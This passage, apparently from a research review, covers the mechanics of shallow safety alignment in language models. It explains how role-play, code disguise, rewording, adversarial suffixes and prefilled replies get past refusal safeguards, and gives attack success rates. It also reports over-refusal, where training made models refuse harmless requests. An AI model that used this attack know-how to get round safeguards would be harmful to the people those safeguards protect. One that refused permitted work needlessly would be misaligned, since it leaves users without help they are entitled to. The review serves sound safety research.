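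They also took harmless requests, added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and altered the model's internal activity as it answered. Pushing the activity along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because a push towards refusal would also produce words like "No". Zhao and colleagues acknowledged, in reply to a reader's question, that the refusal direction may just bring out such words.

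Yeo and colleagues found a similar separation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features related to particular kinds of harm, and others were common to all refusals. Reversing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the harm features seem to help trigger refusal. The researchers then compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. The table shows how much the activity of each kind of feature dropped.

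| Model and outcome | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, model complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, model refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, model complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, model refused | 10% | 5% |

Successful disguises weakened the refusal features more than the harm features in both models, but in Gemma they weakened the harm features considerably too. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on the attack. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed the refusal direction and left the harm direction active. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. Rewording the request with PAIR suppressed the harm direction and left the refusal direction active, yet the model complied, so strong activity along the refusal direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

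Chua and colleagues also measured activity over the first 32 tokens of the reply, where the harm signal returned strongly for the role-play and reworded requests and more weakly for the code. The signal can therefore be missing while the model processes a request but present while it writes the answer. When the researchers trained models to activate the harm and refusal directions together, the average attack success rate fell to less than a quarter of its previous level. This supports the idea that part of the weakness lies in the link between the two directions.

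Adversarial suffixes are less able to hide a request's harm from the model. Like a forced opening, a suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activity at the request's own tokens. It can change only what later tokens receive from them, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the template tokens receive very little. Arditi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study led by Zou in which suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harm. Disconnection therefore seems the likelier explanation for suffixes.

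### How good is the harm signal?

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, give reason for caution about concluding that models recognise a disguised request as harmful and comply anyway. They tested 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and first confirmed that the two signals differ.

The researchers compared two models' signals on requests that one model refused and the other answered. A signal follows the model's own decision if it is higher in each model for the requests that model refuses. If it ranks the requests the same way in both models, it probably reflects something about the requests. The researchers' statistic is 0 when the two models' signals are identical, and it was about 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply would open with a refusal. For Zhao and colleagues' method, it was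 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last template token.

The harm signal was largely independent of the decision to refuse, but it wasn't very accurate. Mishra and colleagues collected 2,248 reworded requests, including disguised harmful ones and harmless ones that sounded alarming. Even with 2,000 training examples of each kind, Zhao and colleagues' method scored a harmful request above a harmless one only 65% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). With the same examples, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 75% without access to any model's activity. More flexible ways of reading the activity reached 81%, but so did a good text classifier.

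With as many false alarms as the models' own refusals, the original version of the method caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the refusals caught 32%. Reading the last template token caught 44%. But this signal mostly tracked the decision to refuse, and part of its advantage came from unusually worded refusals that the researchers' phrase search had missed. The researchers checked 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help.

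A model that answers a well-disguised request may therefore have detected the harm only weakly. The case that detecting harm is disconnected from refusing is stronger for suffixes and forced openings, which leave the request in plain words. Zhang and colleagues' probe at reinserted template tokens also had an easier task, because it read the model's activity after a harmful answer was already in its context.

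Models can also register a problem without acting on it when no safety issue is involved. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examined questions that have no possible answer. In 11 models, the direction that marked a question as impossible was almost unrelated to the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087 (0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction). The models rarely declined these questions in standard refusal language, even when their internal activity registered the problem. The refusal direction therefore doesn't seem to be a general mechanism for declining.

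### Three ways to train the same refusal

All of these studies examined finished models, whose training differed in many ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead trained their own models from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They used three methods to teach each one to refuse: fine-tuning on example replies, fine-tuning on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and a type of preference training called ORPO. The table shows the results for Gemma. WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests, many of them disguised, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

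| Gemma-2-9B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Needless refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Preference training | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Preference training made Gemma most resistant to attack, but the model then refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. With reasoning, it almost never refused needlessly but remained vulnerable to many attacks. The trade-off was less clear in other models. In Llama, preference training led to the fewest successful attacks and the fewest needless refusals of the three methods.

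In all three models, the refusal directions from plain fine-tuning and preference training were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. To find which parts of each model were responsible for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the activity of single parts between harmful and harmless requests and measured how refusal changed. In Llama, the largest effect after plain fine-tuning came from one attention head, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from a late MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). After preference training, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly over the measured parts after both plain fine-tuning and preference training. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects after all three kinds of training.

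How training puts refusal into a model therefore depends on both the method and the model's design. However, preference training used 11,179 prompts because it needs pairs of replies, while the other methods used 20,000, so the data may explain some of the difference. The measurements also vary somewhat between runs. When the researchers ran the same version of Gemma twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to an answer.

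Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe training should produce refusal that does not depend on a few fragile parts, can be strengthened without damaging general ability, and can be corrected with small, targeted edits. They add that none of their methods achieves all three. In Llama after plain fine-tuning, for example, pushing activity strongly towards refusal reduced the score on a knowledge test from 35.5% to zero, while Gemma's score barely changed. But editing a single attention head in Gemma did little to reduce successful attacks, apparently because the other parts compensated.

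The first and third properties conflict almost by definition. If refusal is spread over many parts of the network, a small edit to one of them can't change it much, and if a small edit can correct refusal, a similar edit can probably remove it. The failure to achieve all three may therefore be due more to this conflict than to the training methods. Only the first property concerns depth as this report uses the term, meaning how widely refusal is spread inside the network.

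### What a removable part proves

Arditi and colleagues' result doesn't establish that safety training only adds a filter to an otherwise unchanged model. Removing the direction they identified in the model's activations stops the model from refusing, but this doesn't show that the direction is the whole refusal mechanism. It is even weaker evidence that the model has no trained values that favor refusing.

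Refusals are especially likely to share a removable part, whatever leads to them. A model may have many grounds for refusing, but it expresses them all in nearly the same words, so some late stage of the computation has to bring them together. Yeo and colleagues' features fit this pattern, with separate harm features feeding a common set of refusal features. Arditi and colleagues also searched specifically for a direction whose removal would stop refusals and leave everything else unchanged. Finding one shows that refusal can be separated from the model's other abilities, but not that training changed nothing else. In their preliminary tests, a model without the direction kept its usual chat personality, much of which presumably comes from training too.

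The harm signal doesn't prove that training gave the model a deeper value, because a base model has read plenty of text about burglary and could represent it as harmful without any disposition to refuse. Zhao and colleagues studied only models trained to follow instructions, so they can't tell how much of the signal came from safety training. Nguyen and colleagues included base models and found that each training method moved the refusal direction, which suggests that training did more than attach a refusal to an existing signal. But the same subtraction may pick up mainly harm in a base model and mainly refusal in an aligned one, which would also make the direction appear to move. Ulurmak and Kurban, who surveyed 373 studies, treat it as an open hypothesis, to be tested for each model, that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations.

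A disposition can be widely distributed in a model without being principled. Preference training spread refusal across many parts of Gemma, but the model still refused harmless requests because they sounded dangerous.

Most of this evidence comes from small, open models. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but their suffix test used a model with 1.8 billion. Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their work on a model with about two billion. Outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on models such as Claude or GPT because they don't have the weights.

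## Mathematical accounts of why training stops near the start

Qi and colleagues found that safety training does little to change a model's predictions after the first few tokens of a reply, and researchers have proposed several mathematical explanations. If the usual training objective can't change predictions for later tokens at all, more training of the same kind is useless, but if it changes them slowly, more training might help.

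### How each token changes the expected harm

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses a simplified form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Every complete reply $y$ has a harm score $H(y)$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful, and training adjusts the model $P$ to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[H(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The first term is the average harm of the replies $P$ generates, and the second is the divergence of $P$ from the base model $Q$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on avoiding harm.

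Once the model has written $t$ tokens, its expected harm is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[H(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

The quantity $h_t$ is the average harm score we would get if the model finished the same partial reply thousands of times. Each new token changes this average by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. The changes at any position average out to zero, because $h_{t-1}$ already reflects every possible next token. Young measures their typical size by the average of their squares, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, and calls this the harm information at position $t$. Summed over all positions, it equals the variance of the harm score, so each position accounts for a definite share of that variance.

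Take a reply of two tokens. The first token refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and harm depends on nothing else, so a refusal scores 0 and compliance scores 1. Before the model writes anything, the expected harm is 0.1. A refusal lowers it by 0.1 and compliance raises it by 0.9, so

$$I_1 = 0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

The second token can't change the expected harm, so $I_2 = 0$.

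### The harm horizon

Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ a little at a time, guided by the gradient, which shows how expected harm responds to each parameter. Young's main theorem gives the part of the gradient that comes from position $t$:

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here the quantities are the expected harm after a token and how the token's log-probability changes with the model's parameters. Training can make tokens that lead to more harm rarer, but if all tokens lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training gets no signal for changing their probabilities.

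In the two-token example, a small increase in the log-odds of refusing at the first token lowers expected harm by 0.09 times that increase. Changing the second token's probabilities does not affect expected harm.

Young defines the harm horizon as the earliest position by which harm is settled, and proves that later positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. On this view, shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual objective, and better optimisation or more data would not deepen it.

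The theorem, taken strictly, hardly ever applies. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a reply that opens with a refusal could still turn harmful, and the early tokens never completely settle whether it will. A weaker result fits real models better. It shows that the squared size of the signal at a position is at most a constant times the harm information there, so the signal is small at positions that do little to determine whether the reply is harmful.

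### When turning back still lowers the score

The conclusion about better optimisation depends on what happens if a model starts to comply and then thinks better of it. Suppose the first token refuses with probability $p$. If it complies instead, the second token can still turn the reply into a refusal, with probability $q$, and such a reply scores 0. Expected harm is then $(1-p)(1-q)$, and the signals at the two positions, again measured per unit of log-odds, are

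$$p(1-p)(1-q) \quad \text{and} \quad q(1-p)(1-q)$$

Their ratio is $p$ to $q$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.01$, the signal at the first token is 90 times as strong. Training mostly strengthens the refusal that is already more likely, which in a partly trained model is the refusal at the start.

But a weak signal isn't a missing one. Among all possible models, the one that minimises the objective has a simple form:

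$$P^*(y) \propto Q(y)\, e^{-\lambda H(y)}$$

After a compliant first token, this formula multiplies the weight of continuing to comply by $e^{-\lambda}$ and leaves the weight of recovering unchanged, so the log-odds of recovering rise by $\lambda$. If the base model recovers 1% of the time and $\lambda$ is 5, the ideal model recovers about 60% of the time. The usual objective therefore favours recovery, as long as recovering lowers the harm score. In that case, training is shallow because it stops before reaching the best solution, and Young's claim that further optimisation can't help doesn't follow.

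Recovery lowers the score only if the reply has not already done much harm. A model has usually revealed nothing after five tokens of a harmful answer, so if it then refused, a judge would probably pass the reply. An apology after 500 tokens of instructions undoes very little. The horizon theorem therefore explains failures on long prefills better than failures on short ones, although Qi and colleagues found that most of the damage came within the first five tokens.

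The score may also create an early horizon. In practice it comes from a reward model, and one that based its scores mainly on a reply's opening words would give later tokens no signal, even where they affect the real harm. Young acknowledges that the theory describes alignment to harm as the reward model measures it.

### Replies that turn harmful late

The theorem does not favour early tokens as such. In the earlier example of model B, which has an even chance of stopping at each of ten tokens, the signal has the same strength, about 0.0005, at all ten positions. If a reply became dangerous only after 300 tokens of harmless background, the horizon would lie beyond token 300 and training could reach that far. Young's account predicts shallow alignment only for models and requests where the opening of the reply nearly determines whether it will be harmful.

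The opening of a reply may determine whether the rest is harmful only when the model writes the whole reply itself. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) cut refusals off at random points, added a short passage from a harmful answer and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B then produced harmful replies more than 75% of the time. Some of these refusals had already run for many tokens, so starting with a refusal didn't protect the rest of the reply. In Young's setup, however, the model writes the training replies itself, and it almost never switches from a refusal to a harmful answer unprompted. Such cases therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, and the model gets almost no practice in handling them.

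### Models that assess the request first

A model that reasons before answering should have a later horizon, because the outcome depends on a decision some way into its output. *ShallowDefend* partly tests this by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the decision was right for that conversation and whether a reply followed. The horizon for this reward lies almost exactly at the decision.

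The effect of training did shift. The trained model's predictions differed throughout the assessment phase from those of the same model merely instructed to use this format. The difference peaked around the decision and then faded, as Young's account would suggest. But *ShallowDefend* measured this on a fixed text, an ordinary reply by the base model that contained no assessment or decision, so the curve shows only roughly where training acted.

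The training procedure also illustrates the covariance theorem on a small scale. It compared 16 attempts at each conversation and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. When all 16 ended in the same decision, they received the same reward, so the gradient was zero.

Another result fits less well. *ShallowDefend* overwrote the decision with "comply" and let the model write the reply. The trained models' replies were far safer than those of the untrained versions, even though the reward had ignored what the reply said, and for Llama the forced decision hardly mattered. When *ShallowDefend* instead forced the decision to "refuse" and prefilled the reply with harmful text, training again helped Llama substantially but Qwen only slightly.

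Young anticipates some of this spillover in an appendix. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so training that targets the opening also shifts later predictions. Young proves that these later shifts are uncorrelated with expected harm and calls them irrelevant to safety. The proof depends on the assumption that expected harm is constant after the horizon, and a constant has zero correlation with any change. A later shift could therefore satisfy the theorem and still make the model safer after a prefill. Young proposes a better check, which is to measure the KL divergence at late positions and compare the model's probability of recovering from a harmful opening with the base model's.

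The last assumption is that training changes the model only slightly. Young shows that when $\lambda$ is small, the KL divergence at each position is at most of the order of $\lambda^2 I_t$, so it should be small wherever harm information is small. Real safety training can turn a model that answers most harmful requests into one that refuses them, which is a large change, so this link between divergence and harm information may not hold. The horizon result still holds for large changes, because if harm is settled at some point, the formula for the ideal model gives the base model's predictions beyond that point for any $\lambda$.

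### Rewarding recovery directly

Young's remedy is to add a penalty whenever the model fails to produce a recovery token, such as "Sorry", after a harmful opening that someone else has supplied. Let $p_0$ be the base model's probability of recovering at some position beyond the horizon and $b$ the strength of the penalty there. The best recovery probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + b$$

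A chance of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. A penalty of strength 5 raises the log-odds to about 0.4, a chance of about 60%. The usual objective produces the same shift where recovery still lowers the harm score, but the penalty also produces it where the score no longer changes.

Deep inside a harmful answer, the base model may have only a one-in-a-million chance of recovering, and raising that to even odds would take a penalty of 13.8. Raising the chance of recovery from 1% to 60% at one position also adds about 2.1 to the KL divergence from the base model there, and doing the same at many positions could damage the model's other abilities.

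The formula describes an ideal model that can adjust its predictions separately after every possible opening, which a real network may not be able to do. It also weights the penalty and the KL term equally. In training, the KL term counts openings by how often the model writes them, so the effective penalty can be much larger than $b$ for harmful openings that the model almost never produces. Finally, the formula guarantees nothing about what follows a recovery token, since "I" may begin "I cannot help" or "I recommend the following".

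### Refusals that the base model can already finish

Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization train a model on fixed example replies and don't score them for harm. For these methods, Lyu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began.

In supervised fine-tuning, if the model already gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the gradient on that token's score has size $1-p$. If a base model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.05 at the start of the reply, the gradient there is 0.95. Once the reply reads "I apologize, but I", the model may give "cannot" a probability of 0.98, and the gradient is only 0.02. Fine-tuning therefore mostly makes the model more likely to begin a refusal, because the base model was already likely to complete one.

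Lyu and colleagues prove this formally, assuming that after some position the base model gives every next token of the training replies a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. The gradient of its predictions at those positions is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's scores. They extend the result to a fixed number of training steps, for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The extension assumes a learning rate low enough to keep the whole model near its starting point, so part of the conclusion follows from that assumption.

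The measurements support the idea more than the theorem. Lyu and colleagues gave two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 256 harmful requests, each paired with both a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of response, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The researchers argue that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, but the theorem needs values near 1, and at 0.5 its bound is too loose to rule anything out.

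A base model that continues refusals the way people usually do has little to learn from the later tokens, even if it can't predict any one of them with confidence. Averaged over many example refusals, the training updates at a position cancel out if the base model's probabilities match how often each token comes next. Qi and colleagues' experiment with forced refusal phrases suggests that base models come close to such a match.

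### Incomplete learning and Markov chains

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute shallow safety training to token position. They argue that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many parts of the training objective, while a late token contributes only its own part, and that the signal weakens as it passes through a longer context. Safety training would then be unfinished at late positions, whatever the text there contained.

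This argument would also imply that pretraining fails to teach models to predict tokens late in a document, which base models clearly learn to do. It also fits poorly with Qi and colleagues' finding that training on harmful answers that break off into refusals greatly increases the divergence at later tokens. Training can change a model's predictions at late positions when the training text contains something to learn there.

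Bach and colleagues treat "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as a sign of unfinished learning. They found about 45 per position early in replies to harmful requests and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless ones. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. But probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ must have such tokens, and a harmful word that training had successfully suppressed would be one of them. The counts also come from comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so safety training may not explain the whole difference.

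Penalising these tokens while the model wrote its reply cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty pushes the model further in the direction training had already moved it. The drop shows that this direction is useful at later positions, but it can't explain why training didn't go further.

In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask how much training it takes to make a refusal persist at a chosen position. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, where each state is the text so far. Each training step adds a bias towards staying in a refusal state, with later steps adding less. They prove that enough steps and a large enough learning rate can make the chance of leaving that state as small as one likes.

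In Kao and colleagues' own example, the probability of remaining in the refusal state starts at 0.7, and by the sixth of 65 steps the updates as written push it above 1, which is impossible. They acknowledge that such values can arise and rescale them in their numerical experiments. More importantly, they assume that a model that has begun to refuse never goes back, and that training supplies the bias wherever it is needed. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover replies that someone else has started or explain why training signals are weak at later positions. Young also makes the second objection, and describes a later version of the work as proving that replies converge on harmful states instead.

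All four accounts start from Qi and colleagues' observation, but they differ on what would fix the problem. In Young's account, the fix is a training objective under which later tokens still matter, while in Lyu and colleagues' account it is training text that the base model wouldn't have predicted, such as a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples provide both, so their success doesn't show which account is right.

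A harmless experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could fine-tune a base model on refusals that all end with the same unusual sentence about the weather, a hundred tokens in. Lyu and colleagues' account predicts a strong training signal at that sentence because the base model assigns it a low probability, while Bach and colleagues' predicts a weak one because the sentence comes late. Whether the reply is harmful is determined long before that sentence, so if the model learned it easily, Young's theorem could apply only to training that scores replies for harm.

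### What a prompt can bring back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result about robustness to input changes rather than token depth. They give every sentence a behaviour score $B$ between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and write the model's probability for any text as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

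$P_-$ is a badly behaved component with a small starting weight $\alpha$, and $P_+$ is the well-behaved rest. The theorem also assumes that, whatever the prompt, the next sentence from $P_-$ has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a fixed negative number. Finally, it assumes that the two components remain distinguishable, meaning that on text generated by $P_-$, the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence stays above some $\beta > 0$, however long the text gets.

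Under these assumptions, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. A length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough. The proof works like updating a belief on evidence. A prompt $s$ that $P_-$ would be much likelier to write than $P_+$ shifts the weight towards $P_-$:

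$$\log\frac{\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_s} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the weight of $P_-$ after the prompt. Each sentence from $P_-$ adds more than $\beta$ to the log-odds on average, so even a tiny starting weight protects the model only briefly. If $\alpha$ is about one in 500 million, $\beta$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, three sentences are enough. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

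The theorem shows that a prompt can make the model behave like $P_-$, which may itself behave badly only some of the time. If $P_-$ produces a sentence scoring −1 with probability 0.6 and one scoring +1 with probability 0.4, its average is −0.2, and the theorem guarantees a chance of bad behaviour close to 60%. Near certainty follows only if $\gamma$ is close to −1, meaning that the model contains a component that behaves terribly after every possible prompt. People often wrongly cite the theorem as proof that the right prompt can make any behaviour with a nonzero probability almost certain. Wolf and colleagues encourage this reading when they describe their key finding as a prompt that brings the score very close to −1.

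A nonzero probability isn't enough either. If a model writes one rude sentence in every thousand, at random, whatever came before, no prompt can make rudeness more likely, because the model has no separate rude component for a prompt to select. The theorem covers suppressed behaviours that form a distinct way of writing. It also guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists. The proof draws that prompt from $P_-$, which nobody can extract from a real model, and it doesn't cover the strings of gibberish or stray spaces that change refusals in practice.

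Under stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with a protective system prompt. The system prompt increases the input length that guarantees misbehaviour roughly in proportion to its own length, so it delays misbehaviour but doesn't prevent it.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, using a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in for $P_-$. About three sentences of the copy's text were enough to change the chat model's behaviour, and a protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Even after the change, the chat model's replies mixed disagreeable statements with attempts to avoid them. The estimate of $\beta$ for the base model was a fifth of the estimate for the chat model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to select with a prompt.

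## Training experiments that deepen alignment or strip it away

Comparing finished models can show that shallow training and fragile behaviour occur together, but not that one causes the other. Changing the training is a better test of causation. If small token depth makes a model fragile, training that reaches further into the reply should make the model harder to attack. Researchers can also measure depth in the sense of persistence by seeing how much additional training it takes to remove refusal.

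### Training a model to break off a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the alignment of Llama-2-7B, which had already been aligned. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the model to write the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was zero, so the reply was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ was a random number from 1 to 100, so the reply began as a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to "I cannot fulfill your request." Normal training data rarely contains such replies.

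To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in harmless requests $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$. Training minimised

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The table shows attack success rates before and after. The requests are the study's usual 330 unless the row names another set.

| Attack | Original aligned model | After recovery training |
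|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model's score on a test of ordinary usefulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The harmful openings used in training came from a Llama model and those in the test from GPT-3.5, so the model hadn't just learned to recognise Llama's style. But the test openings were all within the range of lengths used in training, and a Gemma model with similar training often failed on Zhang and colleagues' longer prefills.

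The suffix results are the most informative. Qi and colleagues searched for new suffixes against the retrained model and reported the average of the three most successful of ten searches, which made the test demanding. Nearly one attack in five still succeeded, even though the model recovers from nearly all harmful openings. If suffixes worked only by producing a compliant opening, the model should have resisted nearly all of them. Token depth therefore explains only part of the fragility to suffixes, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' evidence that a suffix continues to weaken refusal after the reply has begun.

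Even the part it seems to explain may be overestimated. Half of the examples were ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement against suffixes could come from extra training in refusing from the first word.

### Stronger suppression of harmful text

In May 2026, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* tried to deepen alignment by changing the order of training examples. It started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that had lost their refusal training, and retrained them with direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. The standard method shows the pairs in random order. The new method sorts them from easy to hard and trains in three stages. A pair is easy if the model's own answer is already closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one.

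The second difference is in the reference model. Direct preference optimization discourages a model from moving far from a fixed copy of itself. The staged method replaces that copy with the latest version of the model after each stage, so the model can move further in total.

The study measured how much training suppressed each token $y_t$ of an unsafe reply:

$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

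Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. With natural logarithms, the standard method made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and the staged method made it about 8,000 times less likely.

Suppression over the whole reply also roughly tripled, so although the result looks like much deeper alignment, the staged method seems to have strengthened the effect of training everywhere instead of shifting it towards later tokens. Prefill attacks became less successful, but the drop was smaller than one might expect from the suppression figures.

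| Model | Prefill, standard | Prefill, staged | Suffix, standard | Suffix, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 31.6% | 13.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

One reason may be that $\delta(t)$ measures how unlikely a particular harmful wording has become, not what the model would write instead. It might refuse or give the same help in other words. The measure is also close to what the training optimises, since preference training directly lowers the probability of unsafe replies. The suffixes came from a search on other versions of the models, so this test, unlike Qi and colleagues', doesn't show how well the new models would resist a search aimed at them.

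The study also gives some evidence on whether the model learned a general principle. The staged method lowered the share of harmful replies from 29.7% to 7.5% on rare kinds of harm, such as malware, that each made up less than 5% of the training requests. On the common kinds, the share fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both are reductions of about three quarters, so the benefit didn't depend on having seen many examples of the same kind of harm. Needless refusals stayed near zero.

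### Training the reasoning as well as the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, training can act on the reasoning as well as the answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the smaller models on 100 examples of reasoning about whether a request is safe. They then used reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for assessing the request's safety, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering something useful along with a refusal. GPT-4o scored the replies.

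On safety data, the KL divergence between the trained model and the model before safety training stayed high throughout the response, whereas Qi and colleagues had found that it fell after a few tokens. On general data it stayed low. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of deep alignment. But KL divergence reflects any change in the predictions, and these models had also learned a new reasoning format, which could keep the divergence high without making them any better at abandoning a harmful answer. A more direct test would be to start the reasoning or the answer with harmful text and see whether the model abandons it.

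The models did resist attacks well. On AdvBench, attack suffixes of the 2023 type succeeded 4% of the time against these models, compared with 11% to 16% against reasoning models trained with three other methods.

On a benchmark that grades reasoning and answers separately, the seven-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 98.9% of the time after the new method and 98.8% after plainer reinforcement learning, which gave a single reward for a safe response. Its reasoning passed 77.9% of the time after the new method but only 27.3% after the plainer training, compared with 24.6% before any safety training. Two models can therefore refuse equally often while differing greatly in whether their written reasoning deals with the danger. Still, the new method rewarded this kind of reasoning directly, so the higher score shows that the model learned to write it, but not that it acts on a principle.

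Even with harmless examples added to the training, the method increased the share of harmless test requests that the model refused from 4.7% to 22.3% on average.

### Putting the decision in one place on purpose

These methods treat concentration as a weakness. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) instead argues that if a short stretch of text determines the rest of the reply, a developer should put a well-trained decision there. Its models write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply.

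The attacks spread a harmful request over several messages so that each message looks innocent. Training with the simplest reward, which checked only the decision and whether a reply followed, raised the average rate of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Instructing the untrained models to use the format gave rates of only 66.3% and 71.8%, respectively, and ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies, using the same conversations, gave 75.9% and 59.9%.

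*ShallowDefend* also trained a Llama model on the same data, keeping the assessment but removing the decision line. The model's safety fell on every test, and against attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision line did much less damage. Reasoning about the user's intent was evidently not enough unless the model also committed to a decision.

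The trained models also almost never switched to "comply" when sampled repeatedly under varied settings. Qi and colleagues had attributed vulnerability to such sampling to shallow alignment and reduced it by deepening the alignment. Here a concentrated decision had much the same effect, so a model can resist random sampling even if its alignment does not extend across many tokens.

Concentrating safety in one place is a weakness only if an attacker can bypass that place. The prefill tests described earlier, which placed harmful text after a forced decision to refuse, weakened the protection, especially in Qwen. *ShallowDefend* assumes that attackers control only the user's messages, which is reasonable for a company that doesn't allow prefilling but not for an open model. Its attacks were also fixed scripts that couldn't adapt to the defence.

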